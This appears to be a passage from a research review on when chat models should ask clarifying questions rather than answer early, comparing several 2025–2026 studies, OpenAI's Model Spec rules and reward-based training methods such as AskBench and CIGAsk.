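Laban and colleagues also grouped conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. They could do this only for Python functions and maths problems, because models usually attempted the other tasks in their first message.

| When the first attempt came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 31 |
| Second fifth | 41 |
| Third fifth | 52 |
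| Fourth fifth | 60 |
| Last fifth | 64 |

They conclude that early attempts harm performance, probably because the assumptions in them conflict with what the user says later. The pattern fits that explanation, but it is only a correlation because the experiment did not fix when the models answered. The models may have answered early on tasks that were harder for some other reason. They also did better on maths than on Python when the instructions were spread over several turns, so if they tended to wait longer on maths, the groups with later first answers would score higher for that reason alone.

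Ending each conversation as soon as the model answered correctly could also have exaggerated the pattern. Suppose a task has six pieces and the model first answers at turn 3. If the answer is wrong and the conversation runs to turn 6, the attempt came halfway through, but if the answer is correct, the conversation stops at turn 3 and the attempt came at the very end. Successful attempts would look late if the researchers measured timing against the turns that took place, but not if they measured it against the number of pieces.

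How the simulated user handled clarifying questions also limits the result. The user chose the piece of information that best fitted the conversation, so if a model asked how fast Jay works, the user would reply that he makes 20 snowballs an hour. But a model that asked nothing also got a new piece at every turn. A question could change the order of the information, but the model would eventually have received all of it anyway.

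Real users volunteer less information. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025) in which people had to convey a complete task to a chat model but revealed all of it only 34% of the time. A user who doesn't think of the melting snowballs may never mention them unless asked. The simulation therefore leaves out the usual reason for asking a question, so asking helps mostly by keeping the model from committing too soon.

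### Rejecting answers that come too soon

To find out whether answering too early causes failures, researchers have to prevent it and see what changes. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the MT-InfoSeek benchmark, part of which consists of logic puzzles. For example, the model might have to work out whether Alice is smart, given a rule that anyone plain and proud is smart. It can ask about one of Alice's traits per turn and may answer at any point.

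The main measure, final sufficiency, is the share of puzzles in which the facts the model gathered leave only one possible answer. It is measured separately from accuracy because a model can guess correctly without enough facts. On puzzles with three missing facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough facts only 38% of the time but answered 70% correctly. Half of these puzzles have the answer "true" and half "false", so a model that was always right when it had enough facts and otherwise guessed at random would get 69% correct (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5). GPT-5 gathered enough facts 96% of the time, so not all newer models stop early.

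In the intervention, if the model answered before asking three questions, the software rejected the answer and told it to ask another question. The model could still ask about any permitted trait, and it could stop after three questions even if it didn't have enough facts.

| Model | Gathered enough facts | With early answers rejected | Average turns | With early answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
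| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 56% | 66% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 28% | 53% | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 83% | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 89% | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The rule clearly helped both Qwen models. The changes for gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5-mini were small enough to be due to chance, and those models already gathered enough facts in most puzzles. Stopping early therefore caused failures, but mainly for models that did it often.

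Huang and colleagues point out that the models took more turns than the rule required, perhaps because having an answer rejected also showed them that they were missing something. An assistant in an ordinary chat would get no such hint, and its software would have no count of the missing facts. The test measured only whether the models gathered enough facts, so it doesn't show how many more answers would have been right.

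A badly chosen question did much less damage than the early answers in Laban and colleagues' study. When a model's first question was about an irrelevant trait but its second was useful, it gathered enough facts nearly as often as when its first question was useful. The difference was no more than five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. This comparison makes recovery look easier than it is, because it includes only conversations in which the model had already recovered by the second turn. Still, a poor question adds only one unneeded fact to the conversation, rather than the page of text built on a wrong assumption that a poor answer can add.

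### Asking up to ten questions

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, varied the number of questions directly. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 underspecified requests to write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. For example, a user might ask it to rank some products without saying by what measure. The model could inspect the database and ask a simulated user questions. The main set had 171 tasks, averaging 3.6 labelled ambiguities each.

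When the model could choose how many questions to ask, it averaged 2.3 per task and got 74% of the queries right. The researchers then told it to ask 2, 4, 6 or 10 questions before answering, and accuracy rose from 65% with two questions to 89% with ten. Accuracy was lower when the model had to ask two questions than when it chose for itself, though it asked about the same number on average. This may be because it stopped at two even when a task needed more.

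The added questions got worse as the target rose. With a target of two, most questions addressed labelled ambiguities. With a target of ten, the model asked about 9.5 questions per task, of which 4.8 addressed labelled ambiguities, 2.9 concerned details that weren't critical, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer. Since the tasks had only 3.6 labelled ambiguities on average, some of the 4.8 must have asked about the same ambiguity as another question.

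Requiring the model to ask ten questions, instead of letting it choose how many to ask, added about 7 questions per task and raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, or about two points per extra question. At that rate, the extra questions are worth asking only if a wrong query is at least about 50 times as bad for the user as answering one more question. That could be true of a query used to decide which customers to bill, but not of a quick look at last month's sales.

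The model also tended to stop before asking all its planned questions. When prompted to list its questions in advance, it listed an average of 4.1 and asked 3.3. After a few replies, it often went straight to writing the query without establishing that the remaining questions were unnecessary. Premature closure can therefore happen even after the assistant has asked some good questions.

### Getting the answer right after asking

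A question helps only if the model then uses the reply correctly. Li and colleagues recorded whether Claude had asked about every labelled ambiguity in a task and whether its query was right. These are the results when it chose for itself how much to ask:

| | Query right | Query wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every ambiguity | 34% of tasks | 9% of tasks | 80% |
| Left at least one out | 40% of tasks | 17% of tasks | 70% |

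Not asking about an ambiguity usually didn't harm the result, and asking about all of them didn't guarantee a correct query. The difference of ten percentage points doesn't reliably measure the effect of the questions, because tasks with fewer ambiguities are easier to cover fully and may be easier in other ways.

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, argue that models now find it harder to use the reply to a clarifying question than to ask the question. They fine-tuned two small models on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company accounts. For instance, a user asks for net sales of "cream and other", the assistant asks which year, and the user says 2018 and 2019. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous (0.3% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 5% for Qwen2.5 7B). Afterwards, they asked about most ambiguous questions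 but still got most of the answers wrong.

| After fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when the question was ambiguous | 68% | 71% |
| Of those, gave the right final answer | 28% | 18% |
| Ambiguous questions answered correctly overall | 19% | 13% |
| Clear questions answered correctly when it answered directly | 38% | 36% |

Su and Healey conclude that the models' critical weakness is in understanding the user's reply. Their figures don't isolate that skill, because the simulated user gave the missing information only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset, and otherwise replied "irrelevant". Some of the failures after asking therefore came from asking the wrong question. The models also got most of the clear questions wrong, so they had trouble with the accounts even when there was nothing to clarify.

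The last row lets us compare the two weaknesses more fairly. If Llama had asked about every ambiguous question and then done as well as it did when it asked, it would have got 28% of them right instead of 19%. If it had asked only as often as it did but answered as accurately as it did on clear questions, it would have got 26% right. The two weaknesses therefore matter about equally for Llama. For Qwen the figures are 18% and 25%, so what happens after it decides to ask matters more.

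Huang and colleagues tested how well models use replies in 20 Questions, separately from how well they choose questions. They gave different models the same questions and replies from completed games and had them guess the answer. Stronger models guessed correctly more often, so some failures came from poor use of information already in the conversation.

### How much of the harm asking could remove

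None of these studies estimated the share of failures that asking sooner or more often would prevent, but their figures allow rough calculations.

| Test | Change | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Python and maths over several turns, 15 models | Every first attempt comes in the last fifth of the conversation | 37% of the lost score |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen3-30B | At least three questions | 35% of cases with too few facts |
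| Logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini | At least three questions | 20% of cases with too few facts (could be chance) |
| Database queries, Claude Opus 4.8 | A target of ten questions instead of a free choice | 57% of wrong queries |
| Company accounts, Llama 3 8B | Asks about every ambiguous question | 11% of wrong answers |
| Company accounts, Qwen2.5 7B | Asks about every ambiguous question | 6% of wrong answers |

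The 37% estimate holds only if answering later caused the entire difference in scores. On the two kinds of task, models averaged about 80 points on the original version, 56 over several turns, and 64 over several turns when they waited until the last fifth of the conversation to answer. Even under this generous assumption, waiting would recover only 8 or 9 of the 24 points lost.

The 57% is high partly because of how Li and colleagues chose their tasks. They started with 300 and kept the 171 that Claude could solve once it had the answers to all the labelled ambiguities. If Claude would have failed the other 129 no matter how many questions it asked, ten questions would remove about 14% of the wrong queries across all 300 tasks. The accounts tests had no such filter, and the models often failed them for reasons that asking a question couldn't fix.

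Combining two of the methods would give a more direct estimate. Researchers could run Laban and colleagues' tasks on current models and reject any answer attempted before the user had revealed every piece. As a control, they could let other copies of the models answer early and then send the same rejection message after the last piece. Any difference in the final scores would measure the damage from the early answers.

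## Training and instructing models to ask

Researchers can test what controls whether a model answers early by changing its instructions or training and seeing whether it asks better questions. A change that works doesn't necessarily remove the original cause, since a strong new reward can override a habit that came from something else. But if changing one part of training doesn't change how often the model asks questions, that part is less likely to be the cause.

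### OpenAI's rules on when to ask

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version includes the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate," according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that clarifying uncertain details is part of understanding what the user wants.

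Stating an assumption often burdens the user less than asking a question. In the earlier example where users spotted four in five wrong answers, r was 1.4, and an assistant that was 90% sure should have asked. If starting with "I've assumed you mean American football" lets users spot 19 in 20 mistakes, r falls to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.725. The expected loss is then about 0.07 from answering and 0.1 from asking, so the assistant should answer.

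The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI wants its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions when appropriate. It also wants them to take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email.

Mowshowitz lists the February rule as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Model Spec. Anything in the context that implies a different preference overrides a guideline, so a developer who asks for direct answers could disable this one without meaning to. Handler and colleagues may have done so in their medical tests, where the prompt called for a "direct" response.

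OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI now wants the model to respond to ambiguous requests by covering all the possibilities if it can, and to seek clarification as needed. Covering every possibility works better for a request with two or three readings than for one with nine. OpenAI also doesn't want a model to treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as the user's own decision, which is a reason not to guess preferences silently.

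These rules have not been enough to make the models ask. Words like "appropriate" and "as needed" leave the model to judge when a question is worthwhile, and OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its released models didn't yet fully follow the document. When Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, it still tended to guess until they told it to ask.

### Why a prompt alone doesn't make a model selective

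Li, Wu and Meng (2026) compared three prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. They used PACIFIC, a dataset of conversations about company accounts that Su and Healey also used, in which about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. The last column gives the F1 score of the final answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | F1 |
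|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 31 |
| Ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 18 |
| Choose at each step whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 48 |

The first two prompts gave the model no choice, so the rates of 0% and 100% are no surprise, but asking every time led to worse answers than never asking. When the model could choose, it asked about clear questions more often than ambiguous ones. (It still scored best with this prompt, perhaps because the prompt also had it reason before acting.)

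An instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" makes a model more likely to ask about any request, but doesn't help it tell which requests need clarification. On average, Su and Cardie's models classified about 357 of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 208 of the 425 clear ones. If they had asked for clarification each time, more than a third of their requests would have been unnecessary.

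Prompting a model to ask questions works better when missing information is easy to detect. On Huang, Qin and colleagues' maths problems, a prompt led to many more useful questions and few needless ones. A prompt can therefore overcome a model's habit of answering, but only if the model can already tell which requests are incomplete. Shaikh and colleagues' prompt made GPT-3.5 ask for clarification more often, but not at better moments.

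### Early ways of training models to ask

Three earlier methods trained models on what happens after a question. One of them, STaR-GATE (2024), has a model practise asking questions, keeps the conversations that led to good results and fine-tunes the model on them. Li and colleagues point out that the method doesn't credit each question separately, so it reinforces useless questions in a successful conversation along with the useful ones.

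ACT (2025) adapts DPO so that preference pairs contrast actions, such as asking and answering. Like STaR-GATE, it doesn't score how much each question helped. CollabLLM (2025) has the model talk to user simulators over several turns and rewards it during those conversations.

Like double-turn labels, all three methods account for more than the next reply. Two methods from 2026 also assign credit to individual questions, which requires a way to measure whether a question was useful.

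### AskBench: a list of what is missing

*When and What to Ask* uses lists of missing details. To make them, a language model removes or blurs some of the details in a question with a known answer and lists what it changed. In one example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. The list includes the patient's age and medical history, how suddenly the pain began and details of the heart trace.

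Training and testing use the same kind of conversation:

1. The model being trained sees the incomplete question and either answers it or asks something.
2. A larger model acts as judge. It knows the original question, the answer and the list, and decides whether the reply is an answer or a question and which listed details any question covers.
3. If the reply is a question, the larger model plays the user and supplies only the details the question asked for.
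4. The conversation continues until the model answers or reaches the last permitted turn, when it must answer.

The rewards are:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be asking | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the listed details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Gives a right answer on the final turn | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the final turn | −1 |
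| Is still asking on the final turn | −2 |

The model makes eight attempts at each question, and group relative policy optimization makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

These rewards discourage early answers, but they don't follow the loss rule. The model loses 2 points for an early answer even if it is correct, however likely it was to be right. The formula also counts the listed details in the latest question whether or not the user has already supplied them, so the model could earn 0.8 by repeating a question. Every training question had something missing, so the model never saw one that it should answer without asking. This is the reverse of training on complete maths problems, where asking never earns a reward.

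The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on AskBench, the benchmark built this way, and on IN3, a separate set of vague and clear instructions for agents. The second column uses a prompt that tells the model to ask for missing information first. The table omits the other half of AskBench, which is about correcting false claims in a question.

| | Untrained | With the prompt | After training | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
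|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskBench: right answers | 33% | 49% | 62% | 57% |
| AskBench: had all the missing details before answering | 21% | 50% | 68% | 12% |
| AskBench: asked a question after getting them all | 0.3% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| IN3: asked about vague tasks | 65% | 59% | 94% | 12% |
| IN3: went straight ahead on clear tasks | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% |

Training reduced early answers but made needless questions more common. The increase was small on AskBench because every prompt there needed clarification. On IN3, the trained model asked for clarification on more than a third of the clear tasks. That was probably only three tasks, since the published rates are consistent with a test set of 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones.

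Asking also explains less of the rise in correct answers than it seems to. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57% of the questions correctly but rarely obtained all the missing details, so at least 44% of its answers were correct even though it still lacked a listed detail. Early answers were often good guesses, or the missing detail didn't affect the answer.

The trained model also got much better at complete questions, where there was nothing to ask. Its score on medical exam questions rose from 65% to 94%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Whatever caused this improvement probably also produced some of the gain on incomplete questions. The same larger model provided the rewards and marked the tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge accepts. However, two other judges agreed with the first judge's final marks at least 96% of the time on 50 sampled AskBench conversations.

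The habit of asking carried over to new subjects. After training on questions about maths and medicine, the model obtained every missing detail for 84% of incomplete graduate-level science questions, up from 15%. However, a language model had removed details from the science questions in the same way as from the training questions, so this doesn't show how the trained model would handle requests that people leave incomplete by accident.

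### CIGAsk: how much the user's response helped

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, measures the value of a question by how much the user's response helps predict the correct answer. At each step, the model can think, ask or answer, and it can ask up to three questions. GPT-4o plays the user. It is given the user's intended reading of the original question but told not to give any figures from the accounts.

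Each question earns credit for its information gain:

IG = log P(y | h, u) − log P(y | h)

where y is the correct answer, h is the conversation up to and including the clarifying question, u is the user's response, and P is the probability that a frozen model gives to the correct answer. The frozen model stays the same throughout training. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained instead, so that its own changes altered the scores, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% for the standard version.

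The total reward for a conversation with one question is

R = F + 0.3 × IG + B

where F is the F1 of the final answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and IG is limited to values between −0.5 and 2. B is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the dataset labels the question as ambiguous:

| | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

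In one example, the user asks for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. Suppose the frozen model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 before the user specifies a year and 0.9 after the user says 2019. The information gain from asking which year is then log(0.9/0.3) = log 3, or about 1.1, which adds 0.33 to the reward. If the model instead asks for "more context" and the user merely repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.3 and the gain is zero. The rewards would be:

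| Question | What the model does | F | 0.3 × IG | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks which year, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.63 |
| Ambiguous | Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | Answers correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
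| Clear | Asks something pointless, then answers correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

(These totals are only a guide, because training rescales the information-gain part separately and applies it to the question itself.)

Li and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the extra rewards, which shows what each contributes.

| What earned a reward | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
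|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| The final answer and information gain | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| The final answer and the bonus | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The first row tests the idea that models answer early because raters can't see what a question leads to. Basing the reward on the final answer was not enough to fix this, since the model still asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions, even with a user who would respond.

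A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. The model made five attempts at each problem, and before this training it had asked no questions in tests. If it asks a question in 1% of attempts, about 95% of the groups of five contain no question, so training has no attempt that asks to compare with those that answer directly. The bonus helps by rewarding the rare questions even when the final answer is wrong.

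Without the bonus, the model's questions also failed about twice as often. Sometimes the model wrote a question and then made up a plausible answer instead of waiting for the user's. To ask questions in a chat, a model therefore has to learn to end its turn as well as to write the question.

CIGAsk made early answers much rarer, but it also led the model to ask many needless questions. The model asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions, which are much more common in PACIFIC than ambiguous ones. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, about 61% of the model's requests for clarification were unnecessary. The same method worked better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones. With the same share of ambiguous questions, about one in six of its requests would have been unnecessary.

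The information-gain reward may encourage over-asking. The penalty for asking about a clear question is 0.3, but the model earns at least 0.3 if the user's reply makes the correct answer at least 2.7 times as probable. This can happen when a clear question is difficult and the reply contains a hint. That would explain why adding information gain to the bonus raised the rate of asking about clear questions from 16.7% to 26.0%.

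The method also improved results on two other datasets, but only after Li and colleagues retrained the model on each. Without retraining, the model trained on company accounts asked for clarification on 5.6% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% of the general factual questions in NQ Open. Its accuracy when answering directly stayed about the same. Li and colleagues interpret the low rates as restraint. But NQ Open comes from the same collection of questions as AmbigQA, and annotators marked more than half of AmbigQA's questions as ambiguous, so the model may have missed most of the ambiguities.

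### Rewarding the question instead of the answer

AskBench and CIGAsk reward the final answer. Two other methods reward only the questions, on the assumption that good questions lead to good results.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to help users book things such as hotels and restaurant tables. The reward has two parts. One rewards the model for writing its reasoning and then a clarifying question in the required format. The other is a language model's rating of the question for qualities such as relevance and specificity, and neither part depends on whether the model completes the booking.

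The share of tasks completed still rose from 26% to 46%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44%. The average conversation also shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so the extra questions seem to have saved time overall. But Acikgoz and colleagues didn't report how many questions were unnecessary, and they acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalise asking too much. The format reward may even encourage it, because a model that reasons correctly that no question is needed gets only partial credit. They also built the training data and the tests from the same part of one dataset, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to other tasks.

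Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used professional writing tasks, where users often leave out things they take for granted. The tasks came from 266 professionals in 25 fields. The researchers gave the model the goal and the background facts, but not the recommended procedure or the requirements for the finished document. The model could ask a simulated user up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the document.

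A question scored 1 if the simulated user needed at least one of the hidden sentences to answer it, and 0 otherwise. The documents met 65% of the requirements on a checklist when the trained model asked the questions, compared with 50% when the untrained model did.

This reward doesn't depend on whether a real user could answer. In a task about planning maths lessons for Year 2, the trained model asked how to create a flexible lesson plan that adapts to the pupils' engagement. A teacher might well have come to the assistant with that question. The simulated user can answer it by consulting the hidden procedure, but a real teacher would have to do some of the work they had hoped to hand over. Every task also had hidden information, so Huang and colleagues couldn't measure whether the model asked when nothing was missing. They tested the model on only one collection of tasks, though it was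 varied.

### Whether better examples are enough

If models rarely ask questions because their example conversations contain few of them, fine-tuning on conversations with good questions should solve the problem. All four studies included such fine-tuning as a comparison.

| Study | What it measured | Before | Fine-tuned on examples | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When and What to Ask* | Had all the missing details before answering | 21% | 58% | 68% |
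| Li and colleagues | Asked about ambiguous questions | 33% (with a prompt that let it choose) | 0% | 87% |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Completed the task | 26% | 29% | 46% |
| Huang and colleagues | Met the writing requirements | 50% | 46% | 65% |

Examples made a large difference only in the first study. Even there, the model given examples asked redundant questions in 11% of conversations, compared with 3% for the model trained with rewards, and its score on realistic health conversations fell by about half.

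This suggests that a shortage of questions in the examples isn't the whole problem, though it could still be one cause. After fine-tuning on PACIFIC, Su and Healey's models asked about roughly 70% of ambiguous questions, while Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model asked no questions on the same dataset, so results depend heavily on how researchers choose and use the examples. The models in the table had also already been trained as chat assistants. A short round of new examples had to counteract what they learned in that earlier training, and the result might have been different if the earlier training had included more questions.

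Acikgoz and colleagues also tested the role of preference data by training another copy of the model with DPO, on pairs in which a successful conversation with a clarifying question was preferred to a failed one without it. This copy completed 45.7% of tasks, compared with 46.2% for the copy trained with their reward, a difference well within the variation between runs. The copy fine-tuned on examples completed only 28.8%. Preference data that favours questions can therefore change a model's behaviour considerably. This fits the claim that ordinary preference data could push models away from asking, but doesn't show that such data has this effect.

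### Simulated users who always answer

The user simulators in these studies are unusually good at answering questions. They have access to what the user wants, respond to every relevant question and never abandon the conversation. In contrast, the shoppers in Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's study gave wrong answers 12% to 17% of the time.

Wrong responses change when a question is worth asking. Suppose a good question gets a wrong response with probability e, and the assistant then gives a wrong answer. The expected loss from asking is now c + er instead of c, so asking is better than answering only when

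p < 1 − c/r − e

With c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.8 if users always respond correctly and 0.65 if they are wrong 15% of the time. An assistant that learned from perfect users would therefore ask when it should answer if it was between 65% and 80% sure of the user's meaning.

Unreliable responses can also make training less effective. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with smaller models as the simulated user. With a 7-billion-parameter model the results barely changed, but with a 3-billion-parameter one the trained assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87%. The researchers checked eight of the smaller simulator's responses, and only one matched what the user was supposed to mean. In one case, a wrong response made a good question look useless. The assistant asked which period the user was interested in, and the simulator said "Fiscal Year 2019" when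 it should have said the first to the second quarter.

The rewards also barely reflect a user's limited patience. CIGAsk penalises asking three questions about an ambiguous request no more than asking one, as long as the questions are properly formed. AskBench's training penalises irrelevant questions but not the effort of answering relevant ones. The regret benchmark, by comparison, penalises every token the assistant writes.

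Of these four studies, only Huang and colleagues' reported a comparison in which people judged the trained model's output. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%, with the rest tied. But they judged how well the questions would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session and didn't have to answer any of them.

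In M R and colleagues' image study, people answered a trained model's questions and got better images after fewer questions. Training can therefore improve questions for real people too, at least for paid participants with a clear goal.
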